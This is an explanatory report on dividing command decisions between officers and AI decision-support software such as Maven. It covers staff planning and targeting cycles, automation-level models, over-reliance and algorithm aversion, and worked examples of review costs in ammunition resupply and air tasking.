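# Human-machine teaming in military command: dividing decisions, training and the evidence on over-reliance

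## How a headquarters decides and what AI decision support does

Human-machine teaming in military command means dividing a headquarters' work between people and software: gathering information, working out options, choosing one and checking the result. Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work for decades. Early programs relied on intricate, hand-built decision trees, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). Newer AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) use artificial intelligence to gather and combine data and to offer assessments, options or draft orders to a person who decides. The US military's main example is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir product for targeting and other headquarters work. By early 2026 every American combatant command held licences for it, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from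 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

AI decision support helps only if officers follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The evidence conflicts on how often they get either wrong, and why. Part of the difficulty is that a decision in a headquarters is rarely made by one person at one moment.

### What the commander decides and what the staff prepares

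A commander has the authority to decide and answers for the outcome. The staff are the officers who collect information, prepare plans and write orders for the commander. From the Green Notebook's *What Are My Options?* (2024), an essay of advice to staff officers, quotes US Army doctrine, under which commanders "drive the operations process" and staffs help them understand the situation by keeping running estimates. A running estimate is one staff section's current account of the facts and assumptions in its own field, such as fuel or enemy strength.

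The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a staff guide of December 2020, gives a worked example. A staff officer notes that the brigade has 200,000 gallons of fuel on hand and infers that it can manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. The officer therefore recommends asking higher headquarters for 400,000 gallons more and setting a limit on the advance in case the fuel does not arrive. The staff provides the fact, the inference and the recommendation, and the commander decides whether to accept the limit.

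The same guide sets out the Army's standard planning method, the military decision-making process, in seven steps. The headquarters receives a mission, and the commander gives initial guidance on how to plan and how long to take. In mission analysis, the staff study the higher headquarters' order, the enemy, the terrain and their own forces, and define the problem. They then develop candidate plans, called courses of action, analyse each by playing it through against the enemy's likely responses, and compare the results. The commander approves one course of action, and the staff write the order that tells subordinate units what to do.

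A commander generally leaves subordinate units at least two-thirds of the available time to plan and prepare. If 36 hours are available, the headquarters therefore has at most 12. The guide's rule of thumb is to spend about half of this time on the steps up to and including the development of courses of action, and the rest on analysis, comparison, approval and orders. A commander who is very short of time can tell the staff to develop only one course of action. This saves the most time, but the staff then has no alternatives to compare.

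The commander formally makes the choice, but the staff narrow it well before then, since the commander cannot choose a plan that nobody drafted. Staffs have begun to use language models at this stage. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe several years of US Army experiments with generative AI in planning events and command exercises. Easier drafting may relieve a headquarters less than expected. Denzel argues in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026) that the scarcest resource is no longer time but "the willingness to say no".

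Targeting has a cycle of its own. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines it as selecting and prioritising targets and matching the appropriate response to them, and divides the work into six phases:

1. The joint force commander, who leads land, sea and air forces together, issues objectives, priorities and guidance, and may delegate the authority to validate targets or approve the target list.
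2. Staffs develop targets, which means studying what each one does for the enemy and what effect an attack would have, and put them in order of priority.
3. Planners weigh the available weapons and other means against each target.
4. Commanders decide and assign forces.
5. Units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Staffs assess what the attacks achieved, and the next round starts from there.

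Several staff branches contribute to this cycle. The intelligence directorate manages collection and analysis, the logistics directorate works out what supplies the operation needs, and a military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) cites an estimate that intelligence personnel perform about 85 to 90 percent of targeting. Even without AI, therefore, most of what a commander approves is other people's judgement.

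The time officers have to check a machine's recommendation varies a good deal. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in advance, as in the 72-hour air tasking cycle that turns a commander's guidance into a day's schedule of US air missions. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that are identified too late for the schedule, usually within the current 24 hours. An officer who has a day can compare the recommendation with other sources, but even a sceptical officer often cannot do so in a few minutes.

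### What the software does

The literature has no agreed definition of an AI-DSS. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define it by six functions. It *ingests* data of many kinds, from sensor reports and weather to social media posts, and keeps them in one continuously updated knowledge base. It *generates* information suited to the user's job, such as a list for a logistics planner of the units most likely to run short of ammunition, with options for resupplying them. It *enables* users to build their own displays and workflows, so a watch officer can set up a screen for one assigned task. It *automates* steps that follow a decision. For instance, once a person approves a target, Maven passes the target information and the fire orders to the artillery units. It *shares* the knowledge base with other authorised users, removing anything a recipient isn't cleared to see. And it *interfaces* with existing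 systems. The Army's version of Maven exchanges data directly with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, which the Army and Marine Corps use to command their artillery, so nobody has to retype target data.

Most worries about reliance concern the generating function, but automation and direct interfaces affect how far a mistake spreads. Retyping data is slow and introduces errors, but it also gives a person another chance to notice a mistake.

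Systems also differ in how much judgement their output contains. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort them into three types: descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. Many real systems combine these types. A system can use the same drone video to show where a convoy is now, forecast where it will be tomorrow, or recommend striking it on a particular stretch of road. Engineers grade the same thing more finely on scales called levels of automation. Wood and colleagues make a related distinction between software that processes intelligence and software that nominates targets. The two may make the same mistakes equally often, but a mistaken nomination can lead much more directly to someone's death.

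An AI decision support system (AI-DSS) gives information or advice, or carries out a step that a person has approved, and a person has to decide before anyone uses force. It differs from an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human input.

That distinction depends on the person. Armed forces speak of a human in the loop, meaning that nothing happens until someone approves it, but Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. The person may examine each recommendation or simply approve it without scrutiny. Several linked systems may also have shaped a recommendation before anyone sees it. Software with no connection to a weapon can still influence a strike, because decisions about transport and supply affect which attacks are possible.

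### Different kinds of AI fail differently

One AI-DSS may combine half a dozen technologies in a single interface, and the habits users rely on to catch one technology's errors may not work for another's.

An image classifier labels objects in pictures as, for example, tanks, trucks or buildings. It learns from examples and tends to fail when new pictures differ from them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the classic case of a classifier trained on winter or European scenes that has to find tanks in a desert. Another case is a classifier trained on sharp images that receives only blurred ones in combat. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model for spotting flooded buildings from above, which may work in Houston but not in a German town. Operators can sometimes, but not always, see the drop in performance. The confidence score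 beside the label is a poor guide because classifiers can be wrong with high confidence.

Data fusion combines many sources into one picture, and its weak point is the quality of its inputs. Sensors miss things, enemies plant false signals, and reports go out of date. The Army's own logistics status reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. A wrong entry in a fused picture misleads everyone in the headquarters at once and in the same way, whereas a wrong entry in a separate spreadsheet may mislead only one section. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect users to check less because users will assume the system "already cross-checks everything".

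Optimisers search for the best schedule or allocation within stated limits. Parcel companies use them to plan deliveries, and they have perhaps the strongest record in ordinary use of all the components. An optimiser solves the problem as entered, so if the stock figure is wrong or a bridge on the route collapsed that morning, it produces an efficient plan that no one can carry out.

Models that forecast human behaviour, such as an enemy commander's next move, deserve more suspicion than models that use physics to predict where a missile will land. Probasco and colleagues compare the problem to tossing a coin, where thousands of tosses will establish that the chance of heads is one half but not how the next toss will land. They also cite research finding that analysts have adequately validated few of the tactical or operational models that are not based on physics. More computing power does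 not obviously help with either problem.

Errors in text from large language models are hard to see because it reads well. CSET warns that the models can present false information confidently, fabricate justifications and make users readier to accept a wrong recommendation. A user can check the label on a desert tank against the image, but checking an intelligence summary means opening the source documents that the summary was meant to spare the user from reading. Probasco and colleagues also worry that users are likely to push a broad assistant into tasks that nobody has tested. Some early products offered a single assistant that would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft courses of action and send commands to a remotely piloted vehicle.

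Agents are programs, now mostly built around language models, that carry out a series of steps using other software. An early mistake becomes the input to the next step, and the officer may see only the finished product. The ways agents and language models fail also change as developers adopt new techniques, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, so a course on last year's faults may mislead this year's operators.

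For most of these failures no reliable automatic warning exists yet. Noticing them falls to the person at the screen.

### Over-reliance, aversion and how to tell them apart

Psychologists and engineers have a vocabulary for how people handle that job. The examples below are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Relying on a system more than its accuracy in the task warrants, whatever the cause | A planner trusts a tool's travel times in the mountains, where they are usually wrong, as much as on the plain |
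| Automation bias | Letting a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence | An analyst reads the label "launcher" and never opens the second image, which shows a fuel truck |
| Automation complacency | Reduced monitoring of an automated system, usually because it has been reliable and other tasks compete for attention | After a month without faults, a watch officer stops looking at the supply feed and deals with the radio |
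| Commission error | Acting on wrong advice from a machine | A battery fires on a friendly position that the software has marked as hostile |
| Omission error | Failing to act because the machine raised no alert | A crew misses a drone that is plain on the radar screen because no alarm sounded |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting a machine's advice when its record warrants following it | After one bad forecast, a commander ignores a tool that has beaten the staff all month |
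| Calibrated reliance | Following a system about as far as its actual accuracy in the task at hand justifies | An analyst accepts labels on clear daylight images and checks those made through smoke |

Writers on military AI often treat over-reliance and automation bias as the same thing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, for example, describe automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on computer-generated solutions. The two are better kept separate, because over-reliance is a pattern in what people do and automation bias is one possible explanation of it. Lack of time is another. An officer with forty nominations to clear before noon may approve bad ones without any bias, because the headquarters has allowed no time to check them. CSET lists organisational biases separately from individual ones for much this reason. Training or a better display would be the remedy for automation bias, whereas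 a lack of time would call for more officers or fewer nominations.

A single commission error does not prove over-reliance. If a system is right nine times in ten and an unaided analyst is right seven times in ten, an analyst who cannot tell the system's good advice from its bad advice does best by always following it, and will still be wrong one time in ten.

Over-reliance and aversion need separate measures because the rate at which people agree with the machine cannot distinguish them. Suppose a system judges 100 vehicles hostile or not hostile and gets 80 right. One analyst accepts all 80 correct judgements and rejects the 20 wrong ones. A second accepts 60 of the correct judgements and all 20 wrong ones. Both agree with the machine 80 times, but the first gets 100 answers right and the second only 60, fewer than the 80 that accepting every judgement would have given. Over-reliance can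 be measured as the share of wrong advice a person accepts, which is none for the first analyst and all of it for the second. Aversion can be measured as the share of right advice a person rejects, which is none for the first and a quarter for the second.

By the same arithmetic, a bad remedy can look good. A third analyst, for example, accepts all the advice and gets 80 answers right. After a stern warning about AI, this analyst rejects half of the advice, good and bad alike. Acceptance of wrong advice falls from 100 percent to 50 percent, but the number of right answers also falls, from 80 to 50. A commander would also want to know which errors the analyst made, since calling a bus hostile and calling a launcher harmless have different consequences.

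### What each kind of evidence can establish

Models of how to divide a task between people and machines, and analyses that break a task into steps, can show where a person could check the machine and where the time or information for a check is missing, but they do not measure what people do. Laboratory studies measure this directly. The experimenter knows which advice is wrong and can vary one condition at a time, so a well-run study can establish cause, though often with students, simplified tasks and nothing at stake. Experiments with cadets, soldiers and officers use participants more like the people who would work with these systems, but a written scenario does not reproduce the conditions of a command post at night.

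Exercises involve whole staffs, working software and time pressure, and can show whether planning gets faster and what a staff does with machine-made drafts. Without a comparison group, they provide weaker evidence about whether the software caused the result, and they lack an enemy who is really trying to deceive the software. Wartime reporting can establish that an armed force uses a system, and sometimes on what scale, but it seldom reveals how often the system's advice was wrong. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that a system's precise role in a given use of force is difficult to identify without privileged access.

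Official investigations of mistaken strikes and shootdowns can trace a failure through the display, the operator, the procedures and the chain of command. They cannot show how often such failures happen, because approvals that went well are not investigated. Laws, policies and doctrine establish what officers are supposed to do, but not what they do under pressure. Tests of remedies, such as a redesigned display, a training course or a mandatory second check, can show whether people then accept wrong advice less often. These tests are most useful when they also measure how much correct advice people began to reject.

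## Models for dividing a decision between people and machines

Engineers call the division of work between people and machines function allocation. Research on it began in 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control. One chapter contained eleven comparisons between people and machines, now known as the Fitts list. Fitts and his co-authors judged people better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once.

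Read literally, the list assigns each function to whichever side does it better. In a headquarters, software would calculate how long 200,000 gallons of fuel will last, and the commander would decide whether to advance without certain resupply. That division still seems sensible, but some of the entries that favour people are out of date. Image classifiers perceive patterns, machine learning systems reason from cases, and no officer can remember as much as a database holds. Fitts and his co-authors noted that they could not foresee what machines people might build. A staff that applied the same rule today would give software most of the work of finding and identifying a target, and keep only the final judgement.

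The list is no help with tasks that neither people nor machines do well, such as predicting an enemy commander's next move. It also treats each task in isolation. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected that giving a task to a machine changes the work that remains. For example, an analyst who once searched images and now reads a machine's labels has a different job and can make different mistakes.

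De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as a theory of how designers usually divide work, not a recipe for dividing it. They add that rival theories, which stress cooperation between people and machines, rarely tell a designer whether to automate a given function. This is a fair defence of the list as a description, but Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

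### Levels and stages of automation

People and machines can share a task. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of underwater vehicles that people operate from a distance, introduced a ten-level scale of automation. The table gives the levels as later writers usually state them, applied to an invented case of a planner who needs a route for a supply convoy.

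| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the planner works out the route |
| 2 | Lists all the possible routes |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Recommends one and sends the order if the planner approves |
| 6 | Sends the order unless the planner vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Sends the order, then informs the planner |
| 8 | Sends the order and informs the planner only on request |
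| 9 | Sends the order and informs the planner only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Chooses and sends orders without reference to the planner |

A difference of one level on this scale can matter a good deal. At level 3 the planner has to compare routes, while at level 4 the planner only has to check one route for problems. If the planner is on the telephone when the recommendation arrives, the convoy waits for approval under level 5 but leaves without it under level 6.

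A single level of automation doesn't show how automation can differ between the stages of a decision. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed setting a separate level for each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, applied the model to army officers supervising several uncrewed vehicles. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026).

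Two hypothetical targeting systems both recommend a strike and wait for approval, so both are at level 5 on the ten-level scale. In the first, officers collect and interpret the images themselves, and the software only matches a weapon to the target. In the second, software selects the images, labels and ranks the vehicles, and passes fire orders to the artillery once an officer agrees. The four-stage model distinguishes them because the second system is highly automated at every stage except the choice.

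Which stage of a decision a headquarters automates affects how well people cope when the machine fails. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review by the US National Academies, draws on experiments that varied the level of automation in simulated tasks. It concludes that AI is most useful, and least likely to leave people unable to step in, when it helps them understand events by combining large and varied data sets. Advice on what to do can help if people can easily see the basis for it, but it may also bias them. Automating a whole function, from data gathering through to action, carries the greatest risk. More automation generally improves results while it works but makes failures worse, which researchers call the lumberjack effect. Intermediate levels keep people somewhat better informed than full automation, but generally not well enough to remove the problem.

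Critics, including the Pentagon's Defense Science Board in 2012, have called such scales unscientific and complained that they fix roles in advance and treat people and machines as interchangeable. The human-factors researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley reply that levels can change during a task, and that designers have to choose some level anyway. Kaber also raised a narrower concern, which Jamieson and Skraaning share in their response to him, that models based on how individuals process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. The scales are more useful for questioning a designer than for predicting how often a staff will err.

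### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers more often describe a person's place in relation to a loop, the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A system with a human in the loop waits for approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts unless someone stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without anyone approving the action or being able to stop it in time. Level 5 puts the human in the loop, level 6 puts the human on it, and the levels above move the human progressively out of it.

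Psychologists describe a person as "out of the loop" when that person has lost track of what the system is doing and why, and so cannot readily take over. An officer approving the fortieth nomination of the morning may be out of the loop in this sense while still in the loop under the headquarters' procedures.

The phrase "a human decides" also does not specify who or what selected the information the human sees. A person can correct only errors that are apparent from the material on the screen or that a search outside it would reveal. Suppose sensors detect 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers, and the software shows an analyst 60 vehicles: 45 launchers and 15 trucks. Even if the analyst approves every launcher and rejects every truck, the five launchers that were never shown remain free to fire. Filtering can also lead to a wrongful strike. If the software leaves out a recent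 report that a family has moved into a building, even a careful reviewer may approve an attack on it.

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and that human control can make things worse. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible. The example shows that a person can be responsible for an action that a machine controls, but it transfers poorly to targeting. A catapult launch lasts seconds, follows known physics and shows at once whether the computer was right, whereas a headquarters may never learn whether the software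 correctly identified the people in a vehicle.

Some recent proposals keep the decision with a person but leave the steps before it to machines. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*, would have machines sense, interpret and act at their own speed within limits that people set, with people taking direct control again at the point of decision. The person would then have to rely on an interpretation produced too fast for anyone to follow. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) separates command (the commander's intent and limits) from control (local execution) and delegates parts of control to AI. In its scenario, a commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle to take a risk that would otherwise fall on soldiers. Under such a scheme, the person's most important work is writing the limits beforehand. A limit that depends on weighing civilian harm against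 military gain is much harder to settle in advance than one such as "Do not cross the river".

### What automation leaves to people

The best-known argument against leaving people only the final judgement comes from industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. The operators then have to watch the system and take over when it fails.

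Vigilance experiments showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Taking over from a machine is even harder than watching it, because skills fade without use and rarely needed knowledge becomes difficult to recall. The operator also needs a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who has only been monitoring must act without that picture, when something has already gone wrong and the work calls for more skill than usual.

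Bainbridge also argued that if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Yet managers may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, in which case the person has no sound standard for disagreeing. Murray and colleagues' decision-maker faces the same difficulty.

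When software in a headquarters handles clear images and ordinary supply requests, the staff are left with harder cases, such as a half-hidden vehicle or a contradictory report. Experience with ordinary cases helps most with these, and the staff now get less of it. Bainbridge also feared that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Officers who now review machine-written courses of action mostly learned to write their own, so early results may overstate how well these tools will work for officers who did not. This is an inference from control rooms rather than a finding about military staffs.

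A counterargument is that automation gives people more time for judgement. Kahn argues that AI could ideally let military users spend more time on higher-level choices, such as whether an attack complies with the law of war, while software handles technical detail. Bainbridge's own paper offers some support for this, citing a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning more during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because they no longer had to fly by hand. However, they reported planning less deeply in abnormal environmental conditions, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with those conditions.

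Both arguments can be right. Time saved on routine work helps judgement if the headquarters leaves that time free, but a commander can just as easily fill it with more target nominations. Judgement also depends on some of the detail that the software takes over. For example, an officer deciding whether a strike is lawful has to know how certain the target's identification is and what evidence supports it.

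Bainbridge suggested giving operators a period of hands-on control in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most training, because their operators encounter so few failures at work. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the argument to the remedies, saying that training, procedures and redesign can each worsen the problem they are meant to reduce.

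### Roles that shift with workload

Newer models let the division of work change during the task. In adaptive automation the system makes the change, either on a timetable or in response to a critical event, a drop in the person's performance or a physiological sign of strain, while in adaptable automation the person makes it. The National Academies cite studies which found that periods of manual work can reduce workload, keep people engaged and preserve skills. They also cite a US Air Force system that takes over a fighter's controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The system has saved several lives, although it may make pilots more complacent.

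Leaving the choice to the person seems to work somewhat better. A 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun found that this approach, called adaptable automation, generally reduced workload and improved performance, though the evidence came from a small number of studies. However, a very busy person may have no time to change the setting. People also do not always hand over work when designers would expect. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation that operators let the computer assign tasks when loads were light, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

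Under the adaptive rule in an experiment by Chu and Rouse, the computer took over decisions once a set number of tasks was waiting. The threshold was one task if the person was also steering by hand and three if an autopilot was steering. A headquarters that applied such a rule to target nominations would give up human review during a surge, when sensors are producing the most reports and an enemy may be planting decoys to cause the surge. It would be safer for the software to take over other work at that point, such as formatting reports or tracking fuel, so that people could keep reviewing nominations.

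Everyone involved also has to know who currently holds which task. This is hard for one pilot and harder for a headquarters that changes shifts twice a day. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, which evaluated an adaptive system in a realistic command setting, reports that most research on adaptive automation has stayed in the laboratory. Laboratory results may not settle whether a headquarters can keep track of who holds each task.

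Playbook control limits the confusion by fixing the possible divisions of work beforehand. The person picks a "play", such as searching a stretch of road and reporting vehicles, and the software fills in the details within set bounds. In experiments with uncrewed vehicles, plays reduced workload, even in conditions their designers had not planned for. Staffs already work from standing procedures, so the idea should be familiar to them. In 2022, however, the National Academies noted that nobody had combined plays with deep learning, the technique behind most current AI.

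### What a day's checking costs

None of these models estimates how much time and effort a proper check takes. The following figures are invented, and the real error rates measured in laboratory and military experiments vary with the task.

Suppose a system nominates 200 targets a day, of which 10 (5 percent) are wrong. One review team checks each nomination independently against the original images and reports. It spends 20 minutes on each and misses 10 percent of the wrong ones. A second team relies on the machine's summary, which it reads for 20 seconds, and misses 70 percent. Reviewers can also reject correct nominations, and people who look harder find more reasons for doubt. In this example, the independent team wrongly rejects 19 of the 190 correct nominations and the second team rejects 4.

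| | Independent review | Review that leans on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | About 67 staff hours | About 67 staff minutes |
| Wrong nominations approved | 1 | 7 |
| Sound nominations rejected | 19 | 4 |
| Nominations approved in all | 172 | 193 |

The independent review stops six more wrong nominations. It takes about 66 more staff hours, or 11 for each of the six, and the force loses 15 more sound targets, at least until someone re-examines them. Leaving staff time aside, the slower review is worthwhile if approving one wrong target does more harm than losing two and a half sound ones. Few commanders would hesitate to choose it when the wrong target is a family home, but the faster review could be better when the wrong target is an empty field and the sound targets are launchers about to fire. The choice is also not entirely up to the commander, because the law of war requires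 attackers to verify targets.

If one officer can do eight hours of careful checking a day, which is probably optimistic, the independent review needs nine officers on duty every day. A headquarters with fewer could check 50 nominations properly and skim the other 150, which takes 17 and a half hours of work. If it picks the 50 at random, between five and six wrong nominations still get through on average. If the 50 include 8 of the 10 wrong ones, only about two get through. Most of the benefit therefore depends on knowing which nominations are doubtful, and a confidence score may not show that.

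Careful checking looks wasteful when the system is more accurate. If only 1 percent of nominations are wrong and the reviewers' miss rates stay the same, the same extra hours stop about one more wrong nomination a day, or one for roughly every 55 hours of extra review. A commander under pressure for staff would be tempted to cut the review. The miss rates would probably also rise, because a reviewer who sees one wrong nomination in a hundred has the monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people could not do.

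Adding reviewers shortens the queue, but each check still takes 20 minutes. Nine officers working in parallel can clear the day's 200 nominations in about seven and a half hours, well within a 72-hour air tasking cycle. If a vehicle will drive away in five minutes, however, there is no time for a full check, no matter how many officers are free. Unless the staff did part of the checking before the vehicle appeared, the commander has to let it go or accept the hurried team's error rate.

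## Who does what in logistics, planning and targeting

How much checking a headquarters can do, and so how far it can rely on software, depends on the job. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco break down two jobs, US Army ammunition resupply and the 72-hour air tasking cycle, into steps and propose an AI-DSS for each job. The time savings they describe are expectations, because neither system exists, although parts of both may be in development. Armed forces already use such software in targeting, and the public evidence on that use comes from official demonstrations, press reports and legal studies.

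### Ammunition resupply

Faster targeting creates a need for faster resupply planning. If Maven lets a handful of people do targeting work that once took a very large staff, the guns will also run out of shells sooner. The planners who resupply them still gather much of their information by voice, email and chat, and keep it in spreadsheets and slides.

Staffs begin by forecasting how much ammunition each unit will need, given the pace of operations, the planned targets and what the enemy is doing. Maven already stores the list of planned targets, so software could estimate how many shells they will require and update the estimate whenever the list changes. An officer would still have to decide how large a reserve to keep for enemy attacks, which the list does not cover.

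Artillery units report what they have, what they have used and what they expect to need over the next 24 to 72 hours. Software could collect these reports and show them to everyone in near real time, but someone at the battery still has to know how many shells are there. An Army project called LOG TAK is working on digital reporting that would be quicker and less prone to error.

The third step is to produce the order. People now validate the incoming reports, find out what each supply point can offer and write the order by hand. Software could keep a draft up to date for a commander to review and send. The review may be a formality when there is enough for everyone, but in a shortage the commander has to decide which unit goes short, based on which part of the battle matters most.

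The last step is a plan for moving the ammunition. It needs trucks, crews and passable roads, and the agreement of the commanders whose areas the convoys will cross. Given a live map of routes and threats, software could produce loads and timetables in minutes, much as it does for parcel companies. Planners could use the time saved to respond faster or compare more alternatives. They would still decide how much danger to accept on the road. Parcel companies do not deliver off-road or under fire, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge, and the Army is still working on that part of the problem.

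All four steps depend on the second, and the Army's stock reports are often incomplete or wrong. Suppose a battery had 550 shells at its last correct count and fired 300 overnight, so it has 250 left. A tired clerk records only half of the shells fired and reports 400 remaining. The battery expects to fire 300 over the next 24 hours, so the software calculates a surplus of 100 and sends the truck to another unit. At a steady rate of fire, the battery runs out after 20 hours.

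Software might catch this mistake. Maven sends fire orders to the guns, so it could subtract the 300 shells in those orders from the last count, get 250 and flag the difference. The result would be wrong if the battery also fired without an order from Maven, lost shells to enemy fire or lent some to a neighbouring unit, so in those cases somebody has to count the shells.

Getting the data may be harder than writing the software. Units treat details of their trucks, drivers and stocks as local administrative records, and the people who keep these records worry that outsiders will misread them. A Pentagon review called for better data sharing twenty years ago. Since then the US military has made real progress in sharing intelligence and the positions of its own forces. But Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find relatively little progress on ammunition, trucks and crews, so a headquarters may have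 more current information about the enemy's vehicles than about its own.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

The air tasking cycle handles hundreds of targets at a time. Every target needs a weapon, an aircraft that can carry it and a qualified crew, and often escorts and a tanker to refuel them. The table uses the timings from US joint doctrine, counted back from the start of the day the aircraft fly.

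| Stage | Hours before flying starts | What the proposed software would do | What people would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Little; the proposal leaves this stage aside | Set aims and priorities |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | Keep one current copy of all target data and lists | Decide what goes on the list, and in what order |
| Weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) | 48 to 18, together with allocation | Show which weapons, aircraft and crews are available | Choose the weapon and plan the mission |
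| Allocation | Same period; the master plan is due at 24 | Generate the schedule | Review it, change it and accept it |
| Writing and sending orders | 18 to 12 | Fill in call signs, frequencies and refuelling times, and produce the documents | Review and approve |
| Execution | 0, for 24 hours | Existing tools already support this stage | Fly the missions and adapt to events |
| Assessment | During and after the missions | Sort reports and images of damage | Judge the effect and decide what to do next |

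Even when everything works, three or four days pass between a commander's guidance and the strike. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War. One of CSET's two authors watched it repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when targets already on file suddenly became urgent and the next day's missions had no room for them. Dynamic targeting is faster, but the few aircraft on standby for it cannot handle several dozen extra targets.

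In target development, the proposed software would mostly do clerical work, which may be where it could prevent the most harm. Planners have recently kept target lists in spreadsheets and slides. Classification rules and poor communications force different commands to edit separate copies, which then stop matching. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with yesterday's copy can still send an aircraft to bomb it. A shared, current list would remove that danger without a machine making any judgements.

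Weaponeering is different because the right weapon depends on what the commander wants the attack to achieve. The aim may be to close a building for a week, put it out of use permanently or destroy only its contents, and each aim calls for a different choice of weapon. Air planners simplify the problem by asking units to promise a set number of sorties a day with a general-purpose load. They match most targets to these sorties and leave the detailed planning to the unit. When a target needs an unusual load, people at the operations centre and the unit have to discuss it.

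Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software is unlikely to do this reliably and that experienced people are still needed. That is their professional judgement, and they give no test results. It is more convincing for a bunker under a hospital than for a truck in an open field, where the standard load already largely determines the choice.

Allocation begins once planners know what each target needs. It is much like parcel delivery, so the same kind of optimiser suits both. Weapons correspond to parcels, air bases to warehouses, aircraft to vans and targets to addresses.

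A small example shows why people find it hard to match aircraft to targets. One aircraft can carry the heavy bomb needed to destroy a bunker, and another can carry only a light bomb, which is enough for a radar. A planner who sends the nearest aircraft to the radar may use up the one that could have destroyed the bunker. That mistake is easy to see with two aircraft, but ten aircraft can be paired with ten targets in 3,628,800 ways, even before tankers are considered. Adding one late target can disrupt dozens of other missions, which is largely why the target list closes 36 hours ahead. Optimisers can work through such changes quickly, and parcel companies use them all day as urgent orders come in.

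A second program or a patient officer can fairly easily check that a schedule puts no aircraft in two places at once and gives each one enough fuel, though nobody can readily confirm that the schedule is the best possible. The check is reliable only if the records are complete and accurate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a target that needs four long-range missiles of one type, and a squadron with two free pilots and two free aircraft that can each carry two of the missiles. Unless the database includes the pilots' qualifications, the software cannot determine whether they are allowed to fire that missile, and someone has to ask the squadron.

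A delivery company can put a price on a late parcel, but in an air plan someone has to judge how much each target is worth, and the software applies those figures literally. If a command post counts for ten points and a radar for four, a program short of aircraft will choose three radars over the command post because they total twelve. The commander may think that absurd. Unlike a language model asked to generate a whole course of action, an allocation program at least starts from targets and priorities that people have set, so an officer who dislikes the answer can check those inputs.

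Allocation now seems to take 12 to 18 hours, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco infer from a 2005 study by three Air Force officers. They expect it to fall to a few hours. Writing the orders takes six hours. If allocation fell to three hours and writing the orders to one, and no other step had to wait, the cycle would be 14 to 20 hours shorter but would still last 52 to 58 hours. Getting it below two days would also require faster target development or weaponeering, where people make more of the decisions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect target development to become faster too, by analogy with Maven's record in artillery targeting, but they don't estimate by how much.

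They also warn that a faster process rarely helps much unless the headquarters changes who decides and who validates. For example, a schedule produced in four minutes will still wait overnight for a board that meets once a day. The Air Force has built digital tools for several parts of the cycle. By their account, only the planning suite KRADOS is connected to live data in working operations centres, and none of the tools appears to manage the whole cycle.

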